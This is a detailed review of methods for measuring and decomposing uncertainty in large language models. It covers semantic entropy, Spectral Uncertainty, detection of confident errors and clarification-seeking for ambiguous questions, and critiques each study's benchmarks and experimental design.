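The table gives AUROC for detecting hallucinated answers, averaged over five datasets. OLMoE routes each token to 8 of 64 experts, and Gemma 4 26B routes each token to 8 of 128, plus one that is always active.

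| Score | OLMoE | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert similarity alone | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Entropy of the router's choice alone | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.770 | 0.584 |
| Classifier trained on all signals | 0.882 | 0.912 |

Expert similarity scores above 0.5 for one model and below 0.5 for the other, so its link with errors seems to reverse, which makes it hard to defend as a measure of ignorance. The combined classifier works very well, but it learns from hallucination labels and uses some signals available in any transformer. Its success shows that the model's internal states contain information about errors, but does not show that the errors come from missing knowledge.

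The experiment's data could support a better test, because the model answered every question in two of the datasets once with supporting evidence and once without. If expert disagreement tracks missing knowledge, it should fall when the evidence supplies the answer. One of these datasets also includes 365 questions about events from January to June 2026, which are a natural source of facts a model has not learned.

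### Confidence before any answer

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, measure uncertainty before the model writes anything. The prompt asks whether the model can answer the question accurately, and tells it to reply only "Yes" or "No". The score compares the values z that the model assigns to the two words:

P(Yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

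A refined version, Internal Confidence, computes this at every layer and at several positions in the prompt, then takes a weighted average. The weights shrink with the squared distance from the last layer and last token. By default, the last layer gets about 72% of the layer weight and the one before it about 27%.

This approach could in principle separate the two Beatles questions. A model that can name all four Beatles should say yes to the first, even if its answers would vary widely, while a model that can't correctly name the writer of Octopus's Garden should say no to the second. The experiments don't test this advantage, however, because they cover only questions with one definite answer, and any remaining ambiguity is assumed to be negligible.

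Chen and colleagues count a question as within a model's knowledge if the model's greedy answer is correct, which they describe as a practical stand-in. Their experiment therefore tests error prediction, and it counts lucky guesses as knowledge and arithmetic slips as ignorance. For two of the three main datasets, they also grade answers with the same loose Rouge-L threshold of 0.3 as Taparia's experiment.

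The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5 14B. The last column shows the best of eight scores computed from generated answers.

| Dataset | Internal Confidence | Semantic entropy | Best score from answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.723 | 0.781 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.626 | 0.663 | 0.715 |
| GSM8K | 0.668 | 0.600 | 0.685 |

Internal Confidence, a score that uses no answers, took 0.2 or 0.3 seconds per question, compared with more than two minutes for semantic entropy. However, on every dataset, at least one score based on answers did better.

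The method does worse on questions where missing knowledge matters most. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, its AUROC was 0.612 for Phi-3 3.8B and 0.556 for Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, plain P(Yes) scored 0.396 and 0.433, which means it tended to be higher on questions the models got wrong. Internal Confidence reached 0.564 and 0.632 on TruthfulQA, but only after the researchers used 100 examples to choose a better layer.

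### How to test for missing knowledge directly

Since errors have other causes too, a direct test would change which facts the model is trained on and keep the questions the same. Researchers could write short biographies of invented people, train a copy of the model on half of the biographies, and then ask it about everyone. Some questions would have a single answer ("Where was she born?") and others would have several ("Name one of her novels"). A valid score should be lower for the people whose biographies were used in training, and shouldn't rise merely because a question has several right answers. The test would also show for how many of the other people the model gives the same made-up birthplace every time, an error that scores based on variation between answers would miss.

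### Are the two kinds separable?

Kirchhof and colleagues doubt that better estimates would resolve the problem, because researchers disagree about what they are estimating. Besides the definitions based on disagreement and on the number of remaining hypotheses, a third defines epistemic uncertainty as distance from the training data. For their coin that might land only heads or only tails, whether this third definition gives a high or low value depends on how much similar data the learner has seen.

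Aleatoric uncertainty has the same problem. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. One school calls this error aleatoric because more data won't remove it from a straight-line model, while another calls it epistemic because a curved model would. The same question arises when a language model is too small to multiply long numbers reliably.

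The main experimental evidence comes from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, in which Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found a high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates across methods that included deep ensembles. Kirchhof and colleagues also report that aleatoric scores were about as good as epistemic ones at detecting inputs unlike the training data, and that epistemic scores were about as good as aleatoric ones at predicting where human annotators disagreed.

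An unfamiliar input can flatten the predictions of every model in an ensemble, as when each model guesses evenly among the four Beatles. This raises the average entropy, so a term that is supposed to exclude uncertainty from ignorance includes it. Better estimation may not fix this, because a model that lacks knowledge of a subject also lacks information about how much randomness the subject contains.

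This evidence predates current models, and the published example is an image classifier trained on ImageNet. It doesn't show that every split fails for language models, and clarification ensembling, which changes the question instead of the weights, may do better. When two scores are almost perfectly correlated, the second adds almost no information to the first. The scores could still have different causes, because the questions in a benchmark may tend to be both obscure and ambiguous.

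The labels are even less stable in conversation, where they can change more than once. If a chatbot asks which Jungle Book film the user means and the user doesn't know, the uncertainty becomes irreducible until the chatbot has another question that might help. Uncertainty from missing knowledge can change in the same way when a search finds nothing. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) also argues for moving research towards interactive systems, since most of it still covers single questions and answers.

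### Defining uncertainty by what reduces it

One reply to these objections is that labels only need to point to a fix that works, even if they don't describe a fact of nature. Kirchhof and colleagues trace this view to the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, for whom the two terms indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful if researchers state what they mean by them and what they want the estimates for.

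*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines uncertainty as epistemic if an available experiment can reduce it, whether or not the experiment involves the model's parameters. If C is something added to the prompt, such as a clarification, a document or worked examples, the reducible part is I(Y; C), the same mutual information that clarification ensembling computes. Whatever uncertainty remains after every available experiment is effectively aleatoric. Uncertainty about the same question could therefore be epistemic for a chatbot with a search engine and aleatoric for one without.

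Hou and colleagues call the uncertainty measured with clarifications aleatoric, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that asking the user would reduce it, so it should count as epistemic. This changes only the label and removes the contradiction. However, we can no longer tell from the label "epistemic" whether to ask the user or search for a document, so we also need to know which experiment produced the result.

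To apply this definition, someone must think of each possible source of uncertainty in advance and obtain the clarifications or documents needed to test it. Even then, lower uncertainty doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the pH question, adding a passage made more of the answers agree on a wrong value.

Testing fixes one at a time can also understate their combined effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add the separate reductions in uncertainty to get the joint reduction in an idealised case with independent sources, but independence guarantees only that the joint reduction is at least that large. Suppose a model knows the names Sterling Holloway and Scarlett Johansson but not which film each worked on. If the user specifies the film, the model still has to guess the name. If the model instead reads the cast lists of both films, it still doesn't know which film the user means. Either fix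 alone leaves the two names equally likely, with an entropy of 0.69, so it would appear useless when tested separately, even though applying both fixes settles the answer.

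## Error detection compared with a single score

A component could help detect wrong answers even if it doesn't measure the kind of uncertainty it is named after. To show this, a decomposition method has to beat a single score computed from the same amount of information. Spectral Uncertainty, which Walha and colleagues built on clarification ensembling, has some of the highest detection scores of any decomposition method, but the single scores it was compared with were computed from far fewer answers.

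### From groups of answers to eigenvalues

Semantic entropy sorts answers into groups, so it treats any two answers as either the same in meaning or different. This caused the BSkyB error, where it put a year and a full date for the same launch in separate groups. Spectral Uncertainty allows answers to be partly similar.

1. GPT-4o writes up to ten clarifications of the question, and the model under test answers each one ten times at temperature 0.5.
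2. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, placing answers with similar meanings close together.
3. A formula called a kernel converts the distance between two vectors into a similarity, from 1 for identical answers down towards 0.
4. The similarities between all n answers form an n × n matrix. Its eigenvalues, divided by n, are never negative and add up to one, so they can replace probabilities in the entropy formula.

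The result, −Σ λ log λ, is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum mechanics. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues after division are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.562 |
| 0.9 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.199 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

If every similarity is either 0 or 1, the result equals discrete semantic entropy. The split into ambiguity and knowledge works as in clarification ensembling, but uses von Neumann entropy instead of the entropy over groups.

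The kernel's γ setting controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Walha and colleagues set it to 1 for most datasets but to 100 for AmbigInst, where answers often list the same items in a different order and so have similar vectors. Under the usual formula, exp(−γd²), two answers at a distance of 0.4 have a similarity of 0.85 when γ is 1 and almost zero when it is 100. On AmbigInst, the method therefore treats most differing answers as completely different, much as hard grouping would.

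### Detecting ambiguous questions

The table gives AUROC for picking out ambiguous items. Predictive kernel entropy is a single score that also uses embeddings but needs no clarifications.

| Dataset | Model | Semantic entropy | Predictive kernel entropy | Clarification ensembling | Spectral Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Phi-4 14B | 0.533 | 0.484 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| AmbigQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.461 | 0.451 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
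| AmbigInst | Phi-4 14B | 0.606 | 0.759 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
| AmbigInst | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.559 | 0.668 | 0.697 | 0.860 |

Spectral Uncertainty beats semantic entropy by a wide margin in every row. Its advantage over clarification ensembling is large on AmbigInst but uncertain on AmbigQA. In further AmbigQA runs with three Qwen3 models, it scored 0.008 and 0.036 higher than clarification ensembling with two of them and 0.005 lower with the third, but these differences are too small to trust with about 200 questions. On AmbigQA, whose questions people typed into Google, most of the improvement over semantic entropy seems to come from clarifying the question, and less from the eigenvalues.

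### Detecting wrong answers

The test for wrong answers covered 300 questions from each of two datasets. Kernel language entropy is a single score that uses an entailment model to measure similarity.

| Dataset | Model | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | Clarification ensembling, total | Spectral Uncertainty, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Phi-4 14B | 0.847 | 0.862 | 0.895 | 0.919 |
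| TriviaQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.716 | 0.720 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Natural Questions | Phi-4 14B | 0.762 | 0.828 | 0.819 | 0.816 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.749 | 0.750 |

The TriviaQA results look impressive, but both methods on the right use total uncertainty, so the test does not evaluate the individual components. Hou and colleagues' test of error detection had the same limitation.

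The methods also used different numbers of answers. The single scores used ten per question. For this test, the clarifier's prompt asked for five rephrasings with the same meaning, which gives 50 answers at ten per rephrasing. In the ambiguity test, the limit was 100 answers and the average was 57.

Walha and colleagues reran the single scores with 57 answers, but only for ambiguity on AmbigQA. Semantic entropy barely improved, while predictive kernel entropy rose from 0.484 to 0.565, so extra answers can help some scores a lot. Cox and colleagues found that using several wordings also helps. More answers and more wordings, rather than decomposition, could explain much of Spectral Uncertainty's lead.

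### A fairer comparison

A fairer test would give every method the same number of answers, say 50, and let the single-score methods draw theirs from several wordings of each question. Researchers would then train two error predictors on the same labelled questions, one using only the total uncertainty and the other using its ambiguity and knowledge components. The components add up to the total, so the second predictor would have all the information the first one has. If it predicted errors better on new questions, the improvement would come from separating the components.

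The result would depend on how the benchmark grades ambiguous questions. For example, one model knows who voiced the snake in each Jungle Book film, and another knows the two names but not which goes with which film. Both have a total uncertainty of 0.693, but it is all ambiguity for the first model and all missing knowledge for the second. If the benchmark accepts either name when the question doesn't specify the film, both models get full marks and there are no errors to detect. If it accepts only the name from the 1967 film, both models are wrong about half the time, and splitting the total again makes no difference. The split would help if the second model's guesses included names that are wrong for both films, because its errors would then come with missing knowledge and the first model's correct answers with ambiguity.

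The closest experiment to this design is by Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. It adds an estimate of ambiguity to single scores instead of splitting a total. The baseline is a small neural network that predicts errors from one or all of six single scores, based on one greedy answer and ten samples. In the extended version, a separate model estimates the probability a that the question is ambiguous. The prediction is then

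(1 − a) × (predictor for clear questions) + a × (predictor for ambiguous questions)

The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3 14B. This ratio measures how much accuracy improves as a system withholds its most uncertain answers. It is 0 if the system withholds answers at random and 1 if the system withholds all the wrong answers first. A language model supplied the ambiguity labels for TriviaQA.

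| Dataset | Scores given to the predictor | Scores alone | With estimated ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA | All six | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | Iterated prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA | All six | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Adding estimated ambiguity improves the results in every row, sometimes by a lot. The estimates often help more than the labels they were meant to predict, even though the estimates are not very accurate (AUROC 0.728 on AmbigQA and 0.622 on TriviaQA). Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label.

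The iterated prompting row suggests another explanation. The labels add nothing there, but the estimates nearly triple the ratio, so the estimates probably contain other information about errors. The paper considers predicting ambiguity from features such as the number of answer groups and the model's internal states, both of which can also predict errors.

The rows with all six scores are the fairest comparison, because the baseline already has most of this information. Estimated ambiguity adds 0.016 on AmbigQA and 0.008 on TriviaQA, and a second way of using it adds 0.026 on TriviaQA. Even the labels add only 0.020 on AmbigQA and 0.001 on TriviaQA. The researchers chose their training settings using the same questions on which they report results, which could produce differences this small.

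On a third dataset, of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, error detection rises from 0.499 to 0.967 when the predictor is given the labels. Both "yes" and "no" count as correct for an ambiguous question in this dataset, so the label is almost enough to tell whether the answer is right.

### Questions with several valid answers

Decomposition should help most on questions with several valid answers, because single scores do badly on them. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The Illusion of Certainty*. Like Bakman and colleagues, they define knowledge uncertainty as the distance between the true distribution of answers and the model's.

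If a question has one right answer, this distance is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. When entropy is high, no answer has a high probability, including the right one, so the distance must be large. When entropy is low, the distance can still be large, because the model may give a high probability to a wrong answer. But if the answers it gives a high probability are usually right, low entropy will usually mean a small distance.

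Neither argument works when several answers are valid. Suppose a model spreads its probability over K answers. If the true distribution matches the model's, the distance between them is zero. If the only right answer is the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability, that probability is at most 1/K, so the distance is at least log K. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no score computed from it alone can distinguish them.

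This proof rules out splitting one set of answers into reliable components without further information. It doesn't apply to clarification ensembling, which compares answers to several versions of the question. But clarification ensembling helps only if the valid answers belong to different readings. It doesn't help with "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", which has one reading and two valid answers, Elsa and Anna.

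To test the theory, the researchers estimated the true distributions from how often facts appear in Wikipedia. For the Frozen question, they counted 188 mentions supporting Elsa and 91 supporting Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The table shows how well four scores rank questions by the model's distance from these distributions. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first three rows are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the last row compares it with two other models. MAQA* and AmbigQA* are the datasets whose questions have several valid answers.

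| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Iterated prompting | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Neural network reading internal states | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

All four scores perform close to chance, including iterated prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues designed for questions like these. But a model's answers can be far from the Wikipedia distribution without being wrong. If a model names Anna 90% of the time and Elsa 10%, its distance is 0.94, even though every answer is correct. The test therefore shows that the scores measure this kind of knowledge uncertainty poorly, but it is weaker evidence that they fail to detect false answers.

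*Why Don't You Know?* provides more direct evidence because it grades whether each answer is correct. Many single scores worked well when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty, but did worse or became misleading when other sources were added. In tests of three open-weight models, the best score also depended on the type of question. Scores combining agreement with token probabilities did best on single-answer questions, while token probabilities alone could do better when several answers were valid. The models' stated confidence did well on ambiguous questions, especially for larger models. A system might detect more errors by recognising the type of question and choosing a suitable score, without decomposing the uncertainty.

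*MAQA* (2024) found that questions with several valid answers hurt error detection much more than ambiguous questions did. Its explanation is that most ambiguous questions still ask for a single answer.

### Which components track errors?

*Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (Guo, Tsai and Lin, 2025) splits uncertainty into four components. The model paraphrases a question, clarifies the paraphrase, answers it and checks the answer. Repeating this chain several times gives four scores. The table gives each score's AUROC for picking out questions that a model answers correctly less than 70% of the time, averaged over four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

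| Component | What the score measures | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Difference in words between the question and its paraphrases | 0.514 | 0.611 | 0.504 |
| Ambiguity | Difference in meaning between paraphrases and their clarifications | 0.526 | 0.471 | 0.448 |
| Operational | Difference between first answers and checked answers | 0.552 | 0.837 | 0.717 |
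| Knowledge | Entropy of the checked answers | 0.868 | 0.949 | 0.955 |

The knowledge component detects errors best by far, but it is an entropy over answers, much like the usual single score with a checking step added. The labels also give it an advantage, because Guo and colleagues based them on the share of right answers among 32 samples. Nearly all the answers being right means that they agree, so the entropy is low, but when fewer than 70% are right, it is low only if one wrong answer dominates.

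The ambiguity component predicts errors at close to chance level, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the clarity of the benchmark questions. They treat a component's ability to predict errors as evidence that it is valid, but an accurate ambiguity score could still fail this test if few questions are ambiguous. Like Taparia and colleagues, they report each component's AUROC separately, so neither experiment shows whether a combination would predict errors better than plain answer entropy.

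*Understanding the Sources of Uncertainty for Large Language and Multimodal Models* separates the effects on uncertainty of prompting, context and the processing of inputs such as images, then identifies which components correlate with hallucination rates in visual question answering and mathematics. The approach doesn't require every component to predict errors. But with many components to choose from, some will correlate with errors by chance, so the chosen ones need testing on new questions.

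### Confident errors

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the total uncertainty is zero, so components that can't be negative and add up to the total must be zero too. Clarification ensembling is a partial exception, because clarifying the question may produce answers the model never gave to the original.

Confident errors also limit how well any score based on disagreement can do. Suppose that 20% of wrong answers and 70% of right answers have zero entropy, and that every other wrong answer scores higher than every right one. The AUROC is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.87, even though the score is otherwise perfect. (The figures are invented.)

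A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, using TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

1. They kept questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5.
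2. They asked the questions again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob answers a classmate's questions in a test.
3. They collected the new wrong answers and measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy.
4. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones and counted the wrong answers above it.

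Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Instruction tuning seemed to make the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors in the child version had a token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's errors were above 0.9. Increasing the Gemma model's size from 9 billion to 27 billion parameters left the certainty of its errors unchanged or slightly higher.

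The introduction to the student version describes Bob as the weaker student, who only needs to pass, so a model may answer wrongly because it is playing Bob. The child version doesn't have this problem, and it also produces confident errors.

These percentages don't measure the share of all errors that are confident, because the experiment excludes questions the model can't answer reliably. That leaves out false beliefs like Gemma's about Walter Matthau's first film. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) argues that errors from false knowledge usually come with low uncertainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* adds a different group of errors, in which the model can answer correctly but a change of context leads it to a wrong answer.

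Changing the context again might expose some of these errors. Of the questions that produced a confident error in either version for Llama on TriviaQA, as judged by token probability, 27% did so in both. Only 4% would be expected by chance, so the errors aren't just noise, but most of them disappeared or became less certain in the other version. A method that varies the prompt could detect this change, which repeated sampling from one prompt would miss. Ordinary paraphrases might not be enough if they all keep the introduction that caused the error.

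A second model can also help. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that different models rarely repeat the same consistent errors. It trains a detector on signals from both the tested model and a second one, which substantially improved detection of these errors across three model families. *Uncovering Confident Failures* applies the same idea to decomposition by adding a knowledge component, which measures how much less similar answers are between models than within each one. If Gemma always answers "The Gangster" and another model always answers "The Kentuckian", the component is high because each model agrees with itself but not with the other. This kind of decomposition can catch errors that a single model's answers would never reveal, but it does so by using new information from other models. It would still miss a misconception that all the models share.

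### Can newer detectors recover these errors?

Two detectors from 2026 look for evidence other than disagreement among samples. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, uses attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much weight to give each earlier token. For each head, the method measures how far the weights P are from an even spread over T tokens:

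divergence = log T − H(P)

With four tokens, the divergence is 0 if the weights are equal and 1.39 if one token has all the weight. The method averages the divergence over the tokens in the answer, and a simple classifier learns from labelled answers which attention heads predict errors.

The AUROC was between 0.835 and 0.846 on TriviaQA for three models, and between 0.891 and 0.906 on TruthfulQA. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, it was 0.78 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. The semantic entropy figure comes from another paper, so the questions and labels may differ.

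In principle, this method could catch confident errors, because attention can differ between two answers that a model repeats equally often. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because that dataset targets misconceptions, but the result covers only 216 sampled questions. Van Dijk doesn't separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones, so the errors the method detects may not be the consistent ones.

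Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, instead steer the model away from its first answer. The model gives its greedy answer, then answers again. Whenever it starts to repeat the first answer, the decoder rejects the token and tries the next most likely one. When asked for the capital of France, the model keeps returning to "Paris", at one point writing "Par-ee". When asked which US state was the last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, it switches from Mississippi to Utah after two rejections. A classifier uses six features of this process, such as the number of rejected tokens, to predict whether the first answer was wrong.

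On TriviaQA, the classifier's AUROC was 0.747 for Llama 2 7B and 0.785 for the 13B model, compared with 0.719 and 0.721 for semantic entropy. But the classifier learned from 1,300 labelled questions, while semantic entropy needs no labels. LARS, which also learns from labelled answers, would be a fairer comparison.

Diversion decoding seems poorly suited to confident errors, because it treats resistance as a sign that an answer is right. If Gemma kept returning to "The Gangster" after every rejection, the method would probably rate the answer as reliable. Abdeen and colleagues don't test such cases separately.

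A direct test would include only questions for which all ten sampled answers agree, with the shared answer right for some questions and wrong for others. Semantic entropy would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on this set, so a detector that scored well above 0.5 would be finding errors that sampling misses. *The DECK Taxonomy* sorts hallucinations by both agreement between samples and the model's confidence in individual tokens. Some consistent errors may have low token probabilities, and a single score that takes little compute could catch those.

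### Cost and access

The methods differ widely in how many answers they need and how much access to the model they require.

| Method | Answers per question | Other requirements | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | Entailment checks | Text, or token probabilities if available |
| Clarification ensembling | Up to 100 | Clarifier and a model to group answers | Text |
| Spectral Uncertainty | Up to 100 | Clarifier and embedding model | Text |
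| Wording, adapter and sampling scores | 15 | Five paraphrases and five trained adapters | Weights |
| Second model reading the answers | 10 | A capable second model | Text |
| Iterated prompting | Several, then more after each one | Grouping of answers | Token probabilities |
| Uncertainty profiles | 2 per chain | A paraphrase and a clarification per chain | Text |
| Feature gaps | 1 | 256 labelled answers | Internal states |
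| Attention divergence | 1 | Labelled answers | Attention weights |
| Diversion decoding | 2, with 3.6 times the tokens of one answer | 1,300 labelled questions | Token probabilities |

Running time depends on more than the number of answers. With Phi-4 on AmbigQA, Spectral Uncertainty took 32 seconds per question, less than a quarter of the time clarification ensembling took, because comparing embeddings is much faster than having a language model group the answers. Semantic entropy took 49 seconds with 57 answers, about 12 times as long as with ten.

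Methods that need only text work with commercial models, but Spectral Uncertainty also needs GPT-4o to write the clarifications. Anyone who can call GPT-4o for every question could also ask it for an answer and flag the cases where that answer differs from Phi-4's. Walha and colleagues don't use this simpler check as a baseline, although the work on confident errors suggests that a second model's answer can be useful.

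## Asking for clarification when the question is ambiguous

When a question is ambiguous, the obvious fix is to ask the user what they meant. For example, if someone asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", a safe answer depends on their age, other medicines and medical history. Getting from the original question to a better answer takes five steps, and each one can fail.

1. The system detects that the question is ambiguous. It may miss the ambiguity, or interrupt a user whose question was already clear.
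2. It works out which detail is missing. It might ask about the type of pain when the user's kidney disease matters more.
3. It asks. Many models answer directly even when they are able to recognise the ambiguity.
4. The user replies, but may not know the answer.
5. The model answers again, and may still get it wrong.

Most experiments test one or two of these steps and simulate the others.

### A probe for vague medical questions

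*Mind the Ambiguity* tests the first and last steps. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from three medical datasets and had a language model, such as GPT-4o, write a vague version of each. The model could leave out details, use less precise words or add a mild contradiction. One original question describes a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, who has had burning on urination for a day, and lists her temperature, blood pressure and examination findings. The vague version mentions only a pregnant woman with worsening pain when urinating who has tried home remedies.

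The resulting benchmark, CV-MedBench, has 1,600 pairs of questions for training and 5,029 for testing. Two people each checked 200 of the vague versions and judged 96% of them ambiguous.

The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before the model generates any of its answer. Its score is

u = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the internal state at the last token of the prompt, taken from one layer. Training on the pairs sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds 0.5, the system asks for clarification.

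Across four models and three datasets, the probe's AUROC for picking out the vague versions ranged from 0.887 to 0.9999. The strongest alternative, prompting the model to rate each question's clarity, scored between 0.436 and 0.828. Answering a question with the probe took about 1.2 seconds, compared with 10 to 26 seconds for semantic entropy.

### What the 9.48% gain measures

To test the repair, the researchers gave the models only vague questions. Whenever the probe's score exceeded 0.5, they swapped in the original clear question, as if the user had supplied every missing detail. No model wrote a clarifying question, and no real or simulated user answered one. The swap also favors the repair by supplying details a user might not know. For example, the pregnant woman's original question includes the absence of tenderness over her kidneys, which a doctor would find by examining her but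 she probably couldn't report herself.

The paper reports an average accuracy improvement of 9.48% over baselines. This figure is the gain in percentage points over never asking for clarification, averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Average accuracy rose from about 51% to about 61%, a relative gain of 18.5%. Gains ranged from 4.8 to 17.5 points. The average gain was 5.8 points over using the model's own clarity ratings to decide when to ask.

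The experiment did not compare the probe with always asking for clarification or asking at random. Either would have done well, because every question was vague and no request could be unnecessary. A system that always asked would have received the clear version of every question. One that asked at random, as often as the probe did, should have done about as well as the probe, unless the probe picked questions where the missing details mattered more. The clarity ratings may have done worse than the probe simply because they triggered fewer requests.

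A test set that includes clear questions would separate these policies. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, and that clarification raises accuracy on those from 40% to 80%. Accuracy on the clear questions is 80% either way. A detector catches 80% of the ambiguous questions and wrongly flags 10% of the clear ones. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Policy | Clarifications requested | Needless requests | Right answers |
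|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 680 |
| Ask at random, as often as the detector | 310 | 217 | 717 |
| Ask when the detector flags a question | 310 | 70 | 776 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 700 | 800 |

Always asking for clarification produces 24 more right answers than using the detector but takes 690 more requests. It is the better policy only if the inconvenience of each request to the user is less than about 3.5% of the value of a right answer. That might be true for a question about drug doses, but probably not for trivia. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), which studies how people make this choice, likewise predicts that uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

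*Clarify When Necessary* (2023) compares methods for choosing which examples to clarify against random choice, with each method limited to a fixed share of the examples. Choosing by the entropy over simulated user replies worked better than choosing at random at every share tested. Fewer than half of the examples benefited from clarification, so asking about every example would have wasted most of the questions.

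### Would the probe work on real patients' questions?

An AUROC of 0.9999 is encouraging, but a probe could reach it by detecting style instead of whether important information is missing. The clear questions are long and full of clinical terms and measurements, while the vague ones are short and plain. Such a probe might flag "What is a normal resting heart rate for an adult?" as ambiguous, even though it needs no clarification, because it is short and plain.

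One way to check for this is to train a classifier on word frequencies alone. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) did so in *Knowing When Not to Answer* for several datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. On a dataset of questions with no known answer, such as whether humans invented or discovered mathematics, word frequencies gave an AUROC of 0.94. On mathematics problems whose two versions differ by a small edit, they gave 0.24, while probes on internal states still worked well. The medical pairs differ by much more than a small edit, and *Mind the Ambiguity* has no word-frequency baseline.

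The medical probe transferred to a dataset covering specialties absent from its training questions. But the same rewriting procedure produced the vague versions in that dataset, so the result is little evidence that the probe detects vagueness from other sources. The threshold for flagging a question may also fail to transfer. For two models, Kamiński and colleagues found that a threshold set on other datasets flagged 94% to 99% of mathematics questions and none of the questions about SQuAD passages, although half of the questions in each set were unanswerable.

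Probes trained on human-written questions show some promise. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested probes on questions from AmbigQA and a similar dataset, and the probes were right 91% to 97% of the time. Their task was easier than the one on which clarification ensembling did far worse with AmbigQA, because they had to distinguish ambiguous questions from versions to which people had added details, whereas clarification ensembling had to distinguish them from questions that were clear to begin with. Zhang and colleagues also ran smaller probes, which read only one to three neurons, on 1,000 mostly clear trivia questions. The smaller probes flagged 1.5% to 11.3% of these questions as ambiguous, which is a more useful estimate of how often a model would ask for clarification needlessly.

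Real patients may pose a harder problem, because the wording of a question doesn't always show that something is missing. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations with chatbots, notes that patients often leave out details because they don't know which ones matter. One patient asked a clearly worded question about how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic.

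Questions that a language model writes to be ambiguous can turn out to be clear in context. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) used a language model to write ambiguous final questions for conversations, but the earlier turns often resolved the ambiguity, so the researchers had to review the questions by hand.

The medical probe might help with real questions, but its published scores don't show that it would. A better test would use patients' actual first messages and have clinicians judge whether a missing detail would change the advice.

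### Finding the unclear phrase

Unlike a probe's score, ShaQ can show what to ask about, because it divides the ambiguity among particular phrases. Lee, Yoon and Lee, who compared ShaQ with clarification ensembling, give an example in which a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or the side of a river.

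1. A language model picks out the ambiguous phrases.
2. For each phrase, it writes three possible meanings.
3. The model under test answers the question five times under every combination of meanings.
4. A language model groups all the answers by meaning.
5. The method calculates how much entropy disappears when each phrase is clarified, averaged over every order in which the phrases could be clarified.

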